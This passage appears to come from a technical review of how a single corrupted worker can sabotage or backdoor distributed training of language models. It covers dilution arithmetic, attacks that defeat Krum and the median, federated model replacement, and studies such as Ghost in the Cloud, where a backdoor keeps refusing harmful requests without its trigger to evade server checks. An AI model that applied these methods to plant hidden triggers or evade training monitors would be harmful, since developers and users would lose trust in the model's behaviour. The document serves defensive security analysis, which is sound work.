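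This weakness is mostly hypothetical for large language models, since their developers probably do not use Krum. It would become a real danger if an operator adopted Krum to guard against a rogue worker.

### Slow drift under a plain average

Under a plain average, a constant push of one standard deviation from a single worker catches up with the accumulated noise after N steps. For a push of zσ, the ratio of drift to noise after T steps is

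z · √(T/N)

and it reaches 1 when T = N/z². The last column of the table uses the 1,200,000 steps that Meta planned for its largest Llama 3 model.

| Workers (N) | Shift (z) | Steps until drift equals noise | Drift relative to noise after 1,200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 35 times |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 25,000 | 6.9 times |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 250,000 | 2.2 times |

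Adding workers helps less than the factor 1/N suggests. If the total batch stays the same, using ten times as many workers gives each a tenth as much text, and the spread between their gradients grows by a factor of √10. The hidden worker can then send a change √10 times larger, so its effect on the average falls by a factor of only about three. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise note that small batches per worker make this kind of attack harder to resist. According to the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack requires a high enough variance between workers.

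These numbers show that a persistent worker can have a statistically large effect, but not that it can build a backdoor. Matching the sampling noise is weak evidence of that, because every training run accumulates such noise for hundreds of thousands of steps and still produces a usable model.

The calculation also leaves out the pull of the honest gradients against any shift that harms performance on ordinary text. Suppose this pull is proportional to how far the parameter has moved, so that a displacement of x produces a pull of h·x. The drift stops where the pull cancels the attacker's push:

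x = zσ / (N·h)

If all N workers sent the same shift, the parameter would settle N times further out than if only one did. Baruch and colleagues tested the case where all workers shift every parameter by 0.5σ, and accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.0 percent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10. One worker among 1,000 would contribute a thousandth of that push, and the honest workers would hold each parameter to a thousandth of the displacement.

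The formula does not effectively limit drift in directions where h is close to zero. Changes in these directions barely affect the loss on clean text, so the drift can continue for as long as the attacker keeps pushing. A well-made backdoor needs exactly these directions, because clean text seldom contains the trigger. Only experiments can show whether a model has enough of them and whether a push of zσ/N along them ever produces a reliable behavior. The attacker also has to keep recalculating the direction, since the change that produces the behavior in today's model may not produce it after another 100,000 training steps.

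### Rules with memory

All the robust rules described so far treat each step separately, which Karimireddy and colleagues proved is a basic weakness. If a rule keeps no record of which worker sent what in earlier steps, attackers can hide a small push in the noise of every step, and on some problems the model never reaches the best solution. The remaining error is proportional to the share of corrupted workers times σ², divided by the curvature of the loss. As the loss gets flatter, this error grows without limit, for the same reason that the drift above does not stop when h is near zero.

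The theorem does not cover a lone worker, because it requires at least 4(1 + log t) corrupted workers, where t is the number of steps. That is four workers even for a single step and, with natural logarithms, about 60 for a million steps.

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

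new momentum = β · old momentum + (1 − β) · gradient

Honest noise points in a different direction at each step, so most of it cancels in the running average, while a steady malicious push does not. Averaging multiplies the standard deviation of the honest noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is about 0.23 at the common setting β = 0.9. A push of one original standard deviation then lies more than four new standard deviations from the mean, so an outlier rule is much more likely to catch it.

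An attacker can still hide at z = 1 within the narrower spread by cutting its shift to 0.23σ. Worker momentum hardly changes the total noise that builds up in the model over a long run, so the drift from this smaller shift takes 19 times as many steps to equal that noise. With 1,000 workers, that is 19,000 steps instead of 1,000, which is still a small part of a long pretraining run.

Ordinary optimizers do not provide this protection. AdamW also keeps a running average of gradients, but it computes that average after the workers' contributions have been combined and can no longer be told apart. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues stress this difference and prove that the momentums of honest workers move closer together as training goes on. In their image-classification tests, combining momentum with a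 robust rule worked best, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, up to 11 of them malicious. Momentum generally helped every robust rule they tried. The best results came from centered clipping (also used by Gorbunov and colleagues), with the previous step's result as the central estimate. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that centered clipping requires knowing in advance how noisy the gradients are, and that its proof covers only runs in which fewer than about a tenth of the workers are malicious, though this limit hardly matters for one worker among a thousand.

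Their own framework measures the error of a rule for combining vectors against the largest distance between two honest vectors. With one attacker among 1,000 workers, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.1 percent of that distance. One rule, which averages the 999 vectors that lie closest together, guarantees an error of at most 0.2 percent. A hidden worker in a plain average already has an influence of about this size, so a better rule cannot remove much of it.

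Watching individual workers over time is more promising. Suppose a monitor adds up the difference between one worker's gradient and the average of the others at each step. Over T steps, the honest differences grow as σ√T and the malicious push grows as zσT, so the push equals the noise after 1/z² steps. For z = 0.2 that is 25 steps, whereas the drift in a model trained by 1,000 workers takes 25,000 steps to equal the noise. The number of workers, N, doesn't affect the monitor's result because it measures the worker's gradient before averaging dilutes the push.

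Checking all the parameters together detects the shift even faster. If a worker shifts each of the 80,000 parameters in the MNIST model by 0.2σ, and the noise in each parameter is independent, the similarity between its differences from the mean at two successive steps would be about 11 standard deviations above the honest level. Real gradients are not independent across parameters, and an attacker could shift fewer parameters, so the true margin would be smaller.

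This kind of monitoring works best when all workers draw on the same shuffled data, because a persistent deviation from the average would then be suspicious. If one worker trained only on computer code and another only on news, honest workers would also deviate persistently. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes how such differences between datasets widen the spread of honest gradients and make malicious ones easier to hide.

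Robust rules can also harm a run with no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. Under the median and similar rules, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75 percent accuracy, because the rules treated gradients from rarer digits as outliers. They warn that gradients in language tasks often have similarly long tails. Language models learn much from rare text, which is a strong reason to keep averaging gradients and look for rogue workers separately.

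In a data center, the operator can also have several workers compute the same gradients and compare the results to find a false one. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the attack would break DRACO, a 2018 method that does this. Such a method requires repeated computation, but it makes no assumption about how unusual a malicious gradient looks, so an attacker can't evade it by staying within normal variance.

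None of these experiments, from those with 51 workers in 2019 to those published in 2024, involved a single hidden worker among hundreds, or a language model as large as those companies now train. For a model with 405 billion parameters, worker momentum would require each copy to keep its own running average. That would take 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or about 6 gigabytes on each of the 128 GPUs that made up a Llama 3 worker. The operator would also have to inspect the workers' vectors before all-reduce adds them together.

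## Inner-product manipulation: turning the update against the true gradient

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack on the direction of the update, whereas the variance-based attack of Baruch and colleagues hides small shifts within the noise. The corrupted workers send a reversed copy of the honest gradient, so that training increases the loss. To do this to a plain average, one worker among 1,000 must send a vector about a thousand times as long as the honest mean. A backdoor may need a much smaller vector, because the honest gradients oppose it less directly.

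### Inner products and descent

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the true gradient is (3, 4) and the update is (2, 1), the inner product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the update is (2, −3), it is 6 − 12 = −6. The inner product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

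In plain gradient descent, a small step from x to x − γU changes the loss by about

−γ · (inner product of the true gradient and U)

With a learning rate γ of 0.01, the first update lowers the loss by about 0.1 and the second raises it by about 0.06.

Proofs for robust rules had mostly limited the distance between a rule's output and the honest mean. Xie and colleagues pointed out that this limit does not fix the sign of the output's inner product with the true gradient. Suppose a rule's error is never longer than 0.5. When the true gradient has length 5, the inner product must be positive. Near the end of training, the gradient may have length 0.1, and the same error can make the inner product negative. They therefore proposed also requiring that a rule's expected output never have a negative inner product with the true gradient.

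### The threshold for a plain average

Let v be the mean of the honest gradients, and suppose q of the N workers are corrupt and each send −εv, where ε is a positive number. The average is then

((N − q)·v − q·ε·v) / N = v · (N − q − qε) / N

It points uphill when the factor multiplying v is negative, which happens when

ε > (N − q) / q

| Workers (N) | Corrupted (q) | ε needed to reverse the average | Length of the average at ε = 1, relative to v |
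|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 99.8% |
| 128 | 1 | 127 | 98.4% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% |
| 25 | 5 | 4 | 60% |
| 25 | 12 | 1.08 | 4% |

At ε = 1, one worker among 1,000 shortens the step by only 0.2 percent. Half of that comes from withholding its honest gradient and half from sending a reversed one. The rows for 128 and 8 workers match the main phase and the final long-document phase of Llama 3 405B's training, respectively.

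Gradient noise lets the attacker send a longer vector without its length standing out. If the random part of each worker's gradient is 30 times as long as the mean gradient v, a vector of −30v has an ordinary length. Averaged over 1,000 workers, it shortens the step by about 3 percent, which slows training slightly but doesn't reverse it.

Adam does not protect against a reversed average, because it divides the average by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. Without noise, Adam could turn a tiny reversed average into full-sized steps uphill.

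The attack also requires knowing v, which a lone worker could only estimate from earlier averages.

### How the attack beats the median and Krum

Xie and colleagues proved that the coordinate-wise median can fail when honest workers outnumber corrupted ones by only one (N − 2q = 1). If every corrupted value for a parameter lies below every honest one, the median is the smallest honest value, which can be negative even when the true gradient is positive. In their example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two corrupted workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1.

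The proof requires noise in the honest workers' gradients. If their values have standard deviation σ, the smallest is on average at least σ/√(N − q − 1) below the true gradient, so the expected median has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is smaller than that. With N = 25 workers, q = 12 of them corrupt, the limit is 0.29σ. The condition gets easier to meet late in training, because gradients shrink as a model approaches a minimum while the noise remains.

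Large values of ε suit this proof, but small ones can work too. If at least one honest value lies below −εv, the 12 corrupted values cover the middle position, so the median is exactly −εv.

Krum is vulnerable to small values of ε because it favors vectors with close neighbors. The corrupted workers all send the same vector, so the distances between them are zero. In another example from *Fall of Empires*, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three corrupted workers send −0.1. Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its four nearest neighbors and selects the value with the lowest total. Each corrupted value scores 0.0244 and the best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 and the update goes the wrong way. A large ε would move the corrupted vectors too far from their nearest honest neighbors for Krum to select them.

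The Krum proof has stricter conditions:

- The corrupted workers must be as numerous as Krum allows, with N − 2q = 3.
- Each honest gradient must be no farther from the honest mean than the length of that mean.
- No two honest gradients may be closer together than the length of εv.
- There must be more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which means more than 20 for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1.

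### The experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using 50 images per step. They let training make some progress before starting the attack and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They corrupted 12 workers to test the median and 11 to test Krum.

| Rule | Training failed | Training stalled | Rule withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
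| Median | ε = 0.1 and 10 | ε = 0 | ε = −10 |
| Krum | ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | – | ε = 10 |

The researchers plotted accuracy and loss over time but did not tabulate final accuracies. Krum failed even though the proof requires more than 14 honest workers at each of these values of ε, so the proof's conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary. In all three settings that broke Krum, a plain average would still have pointed in a direction that reduces the loss. With 11 of 25 workers corrupt and ε = 1, the average would still have been 12 percent as long as the honest mean.

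### A single corrupted worker

Neither proof covers one corrupted worker among many. With q = 1, the median proof's condition, N − 2q = 1, allows only three workers. The Krum proof's condition, N − 2q = 3, gives five workers, four of them honest, which is too few for any value of ε. *LEGATO* (2021), a paper on a defense for federated learning, notes that the attack needs a minimum number of corrupted workers, which depends on the aggregation rule.

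Under the median, a lone attacker among 1,000 workers can shift the result by only about 0.00125σ, so it can reverse the update only for parameters whose true gradient is smaller than that. Krum is again the exception, because it may select the attacker's low-noise vector as the whole update.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) includes tests with one corrupted client among 25 on CIFAR-10. Under inner-product manipulation, accuracy was between 81.5 and 87.8 percent across several robust rules and momentum settings. Most of that spread came from differences between the rules, since the lowest scores all belonged to centered clipping with a very tight limit, which did about as badly when the client merely used wrong labels. Another attack in the same tests, ROP, was much more damaging and reduced the accuracy of centered clipping without momentum to between 57 and 60 percent. A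 lone attacker can therefore seriously harm training under some robust rules, though not necessarily by reversing the gradient, and one client in 25 is forty times the share of one worker in 1,000.

Scaling up the reversed vector helps an attacker against a plain average. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) found that multiplying it by 100 can stop both the mean and the trimmed mean from converging. By the formula above, a factor of 100 is enough for one attacker to reverse the averaged update among up to 100 workers. Among 1,000 workers, it would shorten the step by about 10 percent.

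### Later defenses

Centered clipping with worker momentum did well against the attack of Baruch and colleagues. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, it also withstood reversed gradients from 11 of 25 workers.

Momentum does not remove lasting differences between the workers' data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) addresses these by averaging the updates of small random groups of workers before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. In one test, five of 25 workers were corrupt and the honest workers held handwritten digits sorted by class. Momentum alone was not enough against inner-product manipulation, but also averaging in groups of two improved nearly every rule.

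In 2026, Malinovsky and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with eight of 25 workers corrupt, combining the Muon optimizer with worker momentum, grouping and a robust rule called the geometric median. Under inner-product manipulation, accuracy was higher when the workers' data were more alike. It was 69.1 percent when the data differed strongly, 86.9 percent when they differed less and 90.1 percent when they were nearly alike. Pretraining on shuffled text is closest to the last case, which favors the defender.

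Under the milder attacks, averaging the groups worked at least as well as the geometric median. The geometric median did better against a stronger attacker, who could test four forged messages against the aggregation rule before choosing one. With five of 25 workers corrupt, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 10.0 percent under averaging, no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1 to 36.5 percent under the geometric median.

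Bant, the 2026 defense of Molodtsov and colleagues, applies each worker's gradient separately to a copy of the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small trusted dataset. For a small step, this amounts to checking the sign of the inner product. The researchers trained a detector of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, on data from five hospitals, four of which were corrupt and sent −0.5v. The threshold for a plain average is 0.25 in that case, so the average pointed uphill. The table gives the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

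| Method | F1 without attack | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging with Adam | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Centered clipping | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Centered clipping with grouping | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Centered clipping failed here because it needs an honest majority. Bant needs only one reliably honest worker, along with the trusted data.

### From stopping training to planting a behavior

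Xie and colleagues write that they can "backdoor" the median and Krum, but their attack plants no trigger. The attack makes the model worse on everything, and operators who watch the loss will notice when it stops falling or starts to rise. Someone might use it to delay a competitor, but it would not implant a hidden behavior. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem from attacks that disrupt training.

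A saboteur who avoids detection may achieve little. *SENTINEL* (2026) tests a monitoring method on language models with 0.6 billion parameters and reports that undetected attacks barely changed training. It studies pipeline parallelism, where a corrupted machine handles some of the layers. A nearly unchanged loss on ordinary text is good evidence that sabotage has failed, but a successful backdoor could leave that loss unchanged too.

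The inner product also gives a condition for planting a backdoor. Let b be the direction that teaches the trigger, meaning the direction in which an update reduces the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen answers. An update helps the backdoor when its inner product with b is positive. If one worker sends k·b and the others send gradients with mean v, the average is

((N − 1)·v + k·b) / N

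Suppose b and v have the same length, and let c measure how strongly they oppose each other, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The average then has a positive inner product with b when k > (N − 1)·c.

| Opposition from honest gradients (c) | k needed with 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0 | any positive value |

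The first row is the attack of Xie and colleagues, in which b is exactly −v and all the honest workers push the other way. When b is at right angles to v, dilution still reduces the worker's push to a thousandth, but the honest gradients do not cancel what remains. In the earlier example where noise is 30 times as long as the mean, a vector with k = 30 would have an ordinary length and could overcome opposition of up to about 0.03.

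Honest data opposes a backdoor more strongly when the backdoor also changes ordinary behavior. In the "periwinkle" example, early training on triggered questions would probably also make French answers more likely for other English questions, and honest text would oppose that part of the change. Once the model has learned to use French only when the trigger appears, honest data that never contains the word may barely oppose the backdoor, as experiments on rare triggers in federated learning suggest. Honest examples that pair "periwinkle" with English answers would oppose it directly.

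A positive inner product shows only that one step helps the backdoor, which still needs enough such steps to become reliable. The attack does not have to stop ordinary learning. With c = 0 and k = 1, the average still contains 99.9 percent of the honest mean, so it passes the test that Xie and colleagues proposed for robust rules. Bant's check could also miss the attack. If the corrupted worker adds b to its honest gradient and the trusted data do not contain the trigger, the worker's gradient can still reduce the trusted loss, and Bant would keep giving it weight.

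## Single attackers in federated learning and distributed fine-tuning

Most experiments in which a single participant planted a working backdoor in a shared model come from federated learning. Those attackers had much more influence than one worker among a thousand, because each sent the result of many training steps and usually only 10 to 100 participants sent updates in a given round. The most important finding for a large cluster is that backdoors on rare inputs take less influence to plant than others, because training on honest data barely counteracts them.

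### How federated learning works

In federated learning, a server trains a model without collecting the data. Google uses the method to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). In each round, the server sends the current model to a small, random group of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model for many steps on its own data and returns the total change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

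In a data-parallel cluster, all N workers contribute to every step, whereas a phone in federated learning may take part only once in a whole run. But a selected phone shares the round with perhaps 30 or 100 others, so its update has a weight of 3 or 1 percent even if the system has a million clients. That update can also do more than a single gradient because it combines many training steps. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), clients with about 100 images each went through them five times in batches of 20, for 25 training steps per update.

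The clients' data also differ because each holds one person's photos or messages, so honest updates vary widely. This makes a malicious update harder to recognize than it would be among workers that draw on the same shuffled text.

### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one client can overwrite the shared model in a single round. The server in their experiments computed

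new model = G + (η/n) · (sum of the updates)

where G is the current model, n is the total number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. They set n/η to 100 in both of their tasks. Each update therefore counted for 1 percent, even in the task with 83,293 clients.

The attacker trains a private copy of G on a mix of ordinary and triggered examples until the copy, X, has the backdoor, then sends 100 · (X − G). The server divides this by 100 and adds it to G, which gives X plus the honest clients' contributions. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel, so the new model is close to X. This attack, called model replacement, uses almost the same algebra as the 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues, but the attacker does not need to know the other updates.

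One task was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the model label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. The researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three car images that the attacker had not trained on. The other task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with 100 clients per round. The backdoor made the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word.

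In both tasks, one malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell as honest training continued, faster for some backdoors than for others. An attacker who trained on poisoned data but did not scale up the update failed in this single-round test.

In another experiment, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients for 100 rounds. In the word task, 8 clients out of about 80,000 achieved an average success rate of 50 percent. The server made 10,000 selections in those rounds, so it picked a malicious client about once on average, and one pick was enough. Data poisoning required many more clients. The paper's introduction puts the number at 400, while its results section gives 2.5 percent, or about 2,000.

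Bagdasaryan and colleagues also say that simple data poisoning immediately backdoors distributed learning with synchronized SGD. That term normally includes data-parallel training, but they are referring to a system that applies each participant's update directly to the shared model, whereas a data-parallel run averages the gradients first.

Newer federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This hides an update scaled by 100, which should otherwise be easy to notice. All-reduce has a similar effect in a cluster, although the operator there can inspect individual gradients. In case a server does check updates, the researchers added a penalty for unusual-looking parameters to the attacker's loss. Baruch and colleagues later used a similar penalty for values outside the normal variance.

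### Limits on the size of updates

Sun and colleagues tested whether simple defenses could stop model replacement. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model classify 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labeled examples of the images the attacker targeted.

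Without a defense, the attack's success depended mainly on how often the attacker took part. The researchers tested one malicious client in every round, equivalent to controlling 3.3 percent of all clients, and one in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33 percent. They concluded that the attack weakens as the malicious share falls below 1 percent.

They then clipped each client's update to a maximum length before averaging, with a malicious client in every round. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding a little random noise helped when the limit was 5. The attacker knew the limit and always stayed within it, so clipping worked by restricting the attacker's influence and did not require identifying the malicious client. At a limit of 3, one client among 30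 can move the average by at most 0.1 per round, and one worker among 1,000 could move it by at most 0.003.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise with 1,000 clients in a round, which is closer to the size of a large training run. The backdoor worked after a single round if at least 50 of the clients were malicious.

Their other measurements help explain that number. With a clipping limit of 15, fifty malicious clients can together move the average by at most 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75. Without clipping, the updates needed for five versions of a sentence about pasta were 26.7 to 89.5 long. The attacker had multiplied each change by 80, so the changes to the model itself were 0.33 to 1.12 long. Some of these fit within 0.75 and others do not, which agrees with the clipping test, where five of ten sentences needed updates above the limit.

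One malicious client among 1,000 could move the average by at most 0.015 per round, so it would have to push in the same direction for about 22 to 75 rounds to cover those distances, and longer if honest updates moved the average back. This estimate assumes all clients have equal weight and the direction found at the start remains useful. Under these assumptions, clipping would delay a persistent attacker but might not stop one.

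Backdoors also required a shorter update when the last word of the trigger was rarer and when the word the attacker wanted the model to predict was more common.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) responded with backdoors on edge cases, which are inputs that honest clients rarely have. In one test, the model learned to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The dataset for that test, CIFAR-10, has many airplanes but none in Southwest's colors. In another test, a model learned to rate positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

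The attackers in these experiments had different powers. One could only replace its training data. Another also controlled the training software and used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly pulled its model back toward the shared one to keep the update within a set length. A variant also scaled up the update as far as the limit allowed.

Across five tasks, the attacks worked when 0.5 to 1 percent of clients were malicious. In tests of defenses, the attacker took part in every tenth round. With well-chosen limits, attackers who controlled the training software got past all the defenses, including clipping, Krum, MultiKrum and added noise. In the photograph task, the attacker who could only replace data got past clipping and a rule based on the geometric median, but not Krum or MultiKrum.

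Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who held all, half or a tenth of the rare examples, giving the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In every task, the attack weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, though it remained fairly strong when the attacker held half. This supports the earlier inner-product argument that the force a backdoor needs depends on how strongly honest gradients oppose it. It also helps explain the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients could correct the attacker's changes.

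The table compares one client's weight in these experiments with one worker's weight in a large cluster. Where the server weights clients by how much data they have, the figures are for clients with equal amounts of data.

| Setting | Clients or workers in total | Senders per round or step | Weight of one sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, photographs | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next word | 83,293 | 100 | 1% |
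| Sun and colleagues, digits | 3,383 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, photographs | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, next word | 80,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Data-parallel run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues, designed to test whether defenses treat honest clients fairly, is closer to data-parallel training. They randomly divided CIFAR-10 among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One attacker, able to change only its data, participated in 50 consecutive rounds. It succeeded in implanting the backdoor under plain averaging but not under Krum.

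With equal weights, that attacker supplied about 1.1 percent of each average, not much more than the 0.78 percent that one worker supplied in the main phase of Llama 3 405B's training. So a participant with roughly the weight of a real data-parallel worker can plant a backdoor through its data alone. But this attacker sent whole updates rather than single gradients, and the task was classifying small photographs.

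Wang and colleagues also proved that a network that small input changes can fool has a backdoored version nearby. The necessary change to one layer's weights is at most

ε · √k / ρ

where k is the number of backdoor examples, ε is the size of the input changes that fool the original network, and ρ is a number that is small when the layer responds to different examples in similar ways. The proof assumes that no example's response is a combination of the others, which is impossible if there are more examples than units in the layer. Large language models train on trillions of tokens and have layers with thousands of units, so the theorem does not apply to them.

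### Realistic numbers of malicious clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most attack research assumes far too many malicious clients. Some attacks require 25 percent of clients to be malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so that would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1 percent realistic for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01 percent for one who breaks into devices and rewrites their updates (model poisoning). For Gboard, even 0.01 percent would be 100,000 phones.

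They tested untargeted attacks, which aim to reduce accuracy on all inputs, and did not test backdoors. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

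The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, but it lost ten percentage points of accuracy on FEMNIST, a considerable drop when only one client in 10,000 is malicious. Simple defenses such as clipping did much better. With robust rules, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

These results are consistent with the 2017 proof. The server selected 25 to 50 clients per round, so with 0.01 percent of clients malicious, a malicious client would be selected only about once every 200 to 400 rounds. A corrupted worker in a cluster takes part in every step, so the percentages in this study do not apply directly to clusters. The results also do not show whether backdoors work, because honest gradients counteract a backdoor on rare inputs much less than they counteract an attack on overall accuracy.

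Shejwalkar and colleagues also discuss federated learning among up to 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, where everyone takes part in every round. This setting is closer to a training cluster. They found data poisoning completely ineffective there and considered model poisoning unlikely, since professionals maintain the software and contracts bind the participants. An AI company's cluster has similar protection, but this affects how likely an attacker is to gain control of a worker, not what the attacker could do afterward.

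### "Ghost in the Cloud"

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack by a single participant on a shared large language model. Participants at different sites train the model and send their changes to a server. The attacker tries to make the model answer harmful requests only when they contain a trigger. In tests on three models with safety training, the attack success rate was 80 percent and the detection rate was 7 percent.

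The server used two checks. The first rejected updates that made the model worse at its intended task, so the attacker limited changes that would hurt that task. The second sent harmful requests to the submitted models and looked for harmful answers, so the attacker trained its model to keep refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A server that does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in its test requests.

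The paper's abstract does not give the number of participants, so the attacker's share of each update is uncertain. It would be 10 percent with ten equal participants and 0.1 percent with a thousand. In an earlier workshop abstract, Tang and colleagues reported that "a few attackers" achieved success rates above 70 percent, although they also wrote that a single one can implant the trigger. According to a summary on a co-author's website, they had in mind projects like INTELLECT-1, a language model trained jointly at sites in several countries. Such projects usually have few participants, so the attacker probably supplied at least several percent of each update. The result is good evidence that one site can backdoor a language model during fine-tuning, but weak evidence about one worker among a thousand.

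The attacker's goal was also relatively easy. A model with safety training can often still produce the answers it has learned to refuse, so the backdoor only has to turn off the refusal. Teaching a model a new behavior could require a larger change.

### Attackers who avoid dilution

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who holds only part of a model. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on financial conversations, using pipeline parallelism with four stages of four layers each. Each stage ran on a different node (a participating machine), and the attacker controlled the second. The attacker saw only the numbers passed between stages, not the training text or the model's answers.

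Before the run, the attacker trained only the second stage of the public base model to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present and to refuse them otherwise. The difference between the trained stage and the original gave the direction of the backdoor. During fine-tuning, the attacker added a tenth of this difference to its stage every 25 steps until it had added all of it.

A separate model, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. After ordinary fine-tuning, 80 percent were safe. After the attack, only 6 percent were safe when the trigger was present, an attack success rate of 94 percent. The loss on financial conversations hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start of fine-tuning, the same safety training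 erased the backdoor.

Averaging does not dilute this attack because only the attacker's node holds the second stage, which contains a quarter of the model's layers. For those layers, N is 1 in the formula for the average gradient. The attacker also changes the parameters directly instead of sending a false gradient.

A data-parallel run with pipeline stages is harder to attack in this way. Suppose 64 nodes each hold a copy of the second stage, and the attacker controls one of them. A false gradient from that node has a weight of 1/64 in the average. If the attacker instead edits the parameters on that node, only that copy changes, and the backdoor reaches the finished model only if the operator saves that copy.

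The risk is greater in sharded runs, where an attacker can bypass the averaging by rewriting one chip's slice of the parameters. That slice is usually much smaller than a quarter of the model, though, and Ersoy and colleagues did not test how small a part can carry a backdoor.

Earlier work on split models mostly concerned sabotage. Lu, Dai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a malicious pipeline stage can ruin training by corrupting the numbers it passes on, damage that is easy to notice in the loss. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) describes a similar weakness in split learning, where a single malicious client can severely disrupt training because clients update the model one after another instead of averaging their updates.

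Reinforcement learning gives an attacker another way to avoid being averaged out. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (*Hail to the Thief*, 2026) attacked a decentralized version of GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those with the highest rewards. The nodes exchange these answers as text. Each answer receives a single score, which makes every word in it more or less likely in future, so an attacker can add unwanted text to a correct answer and still earn the full reward.

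Gensyn, a company involved in the research, reports in its summary *Hail to the Thief* that one compromised node can affect the others within a few iterations. When honest nodes train on the attacker's answer, their gradients also push toward the unwanted text. Averaging therefore dilutes the attack less than if only the attacker's gradient pushed that way, although honest answers still compete with the attacker's.

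### One gradient among a thousand

Model replacement is unlikely to work unnoticed in a large cluster because it needs an enormous vector, and per-worker clipping and Adam limit that vector's effect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than repeated poisoning even in federated learning, but adds that a lone client's backdoor may fade over successive rounds.

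A slow attack is more plausible. The clipping test with 1,000 clients suggested that one client would need about 22 to 75 rounds to move the model far enough. Each client's update combined many training steps, while a data-parallel worker sends one gradient per step. With 25 steps per update, as in the digit experiment, a worker would need to send 25 gradients to match one update if the steps all point the same way, or about five if they point in random directions and partly cancel. The attack would then take roughly 100 to 2,000 training steps, a tiny part of a long pretraining run.

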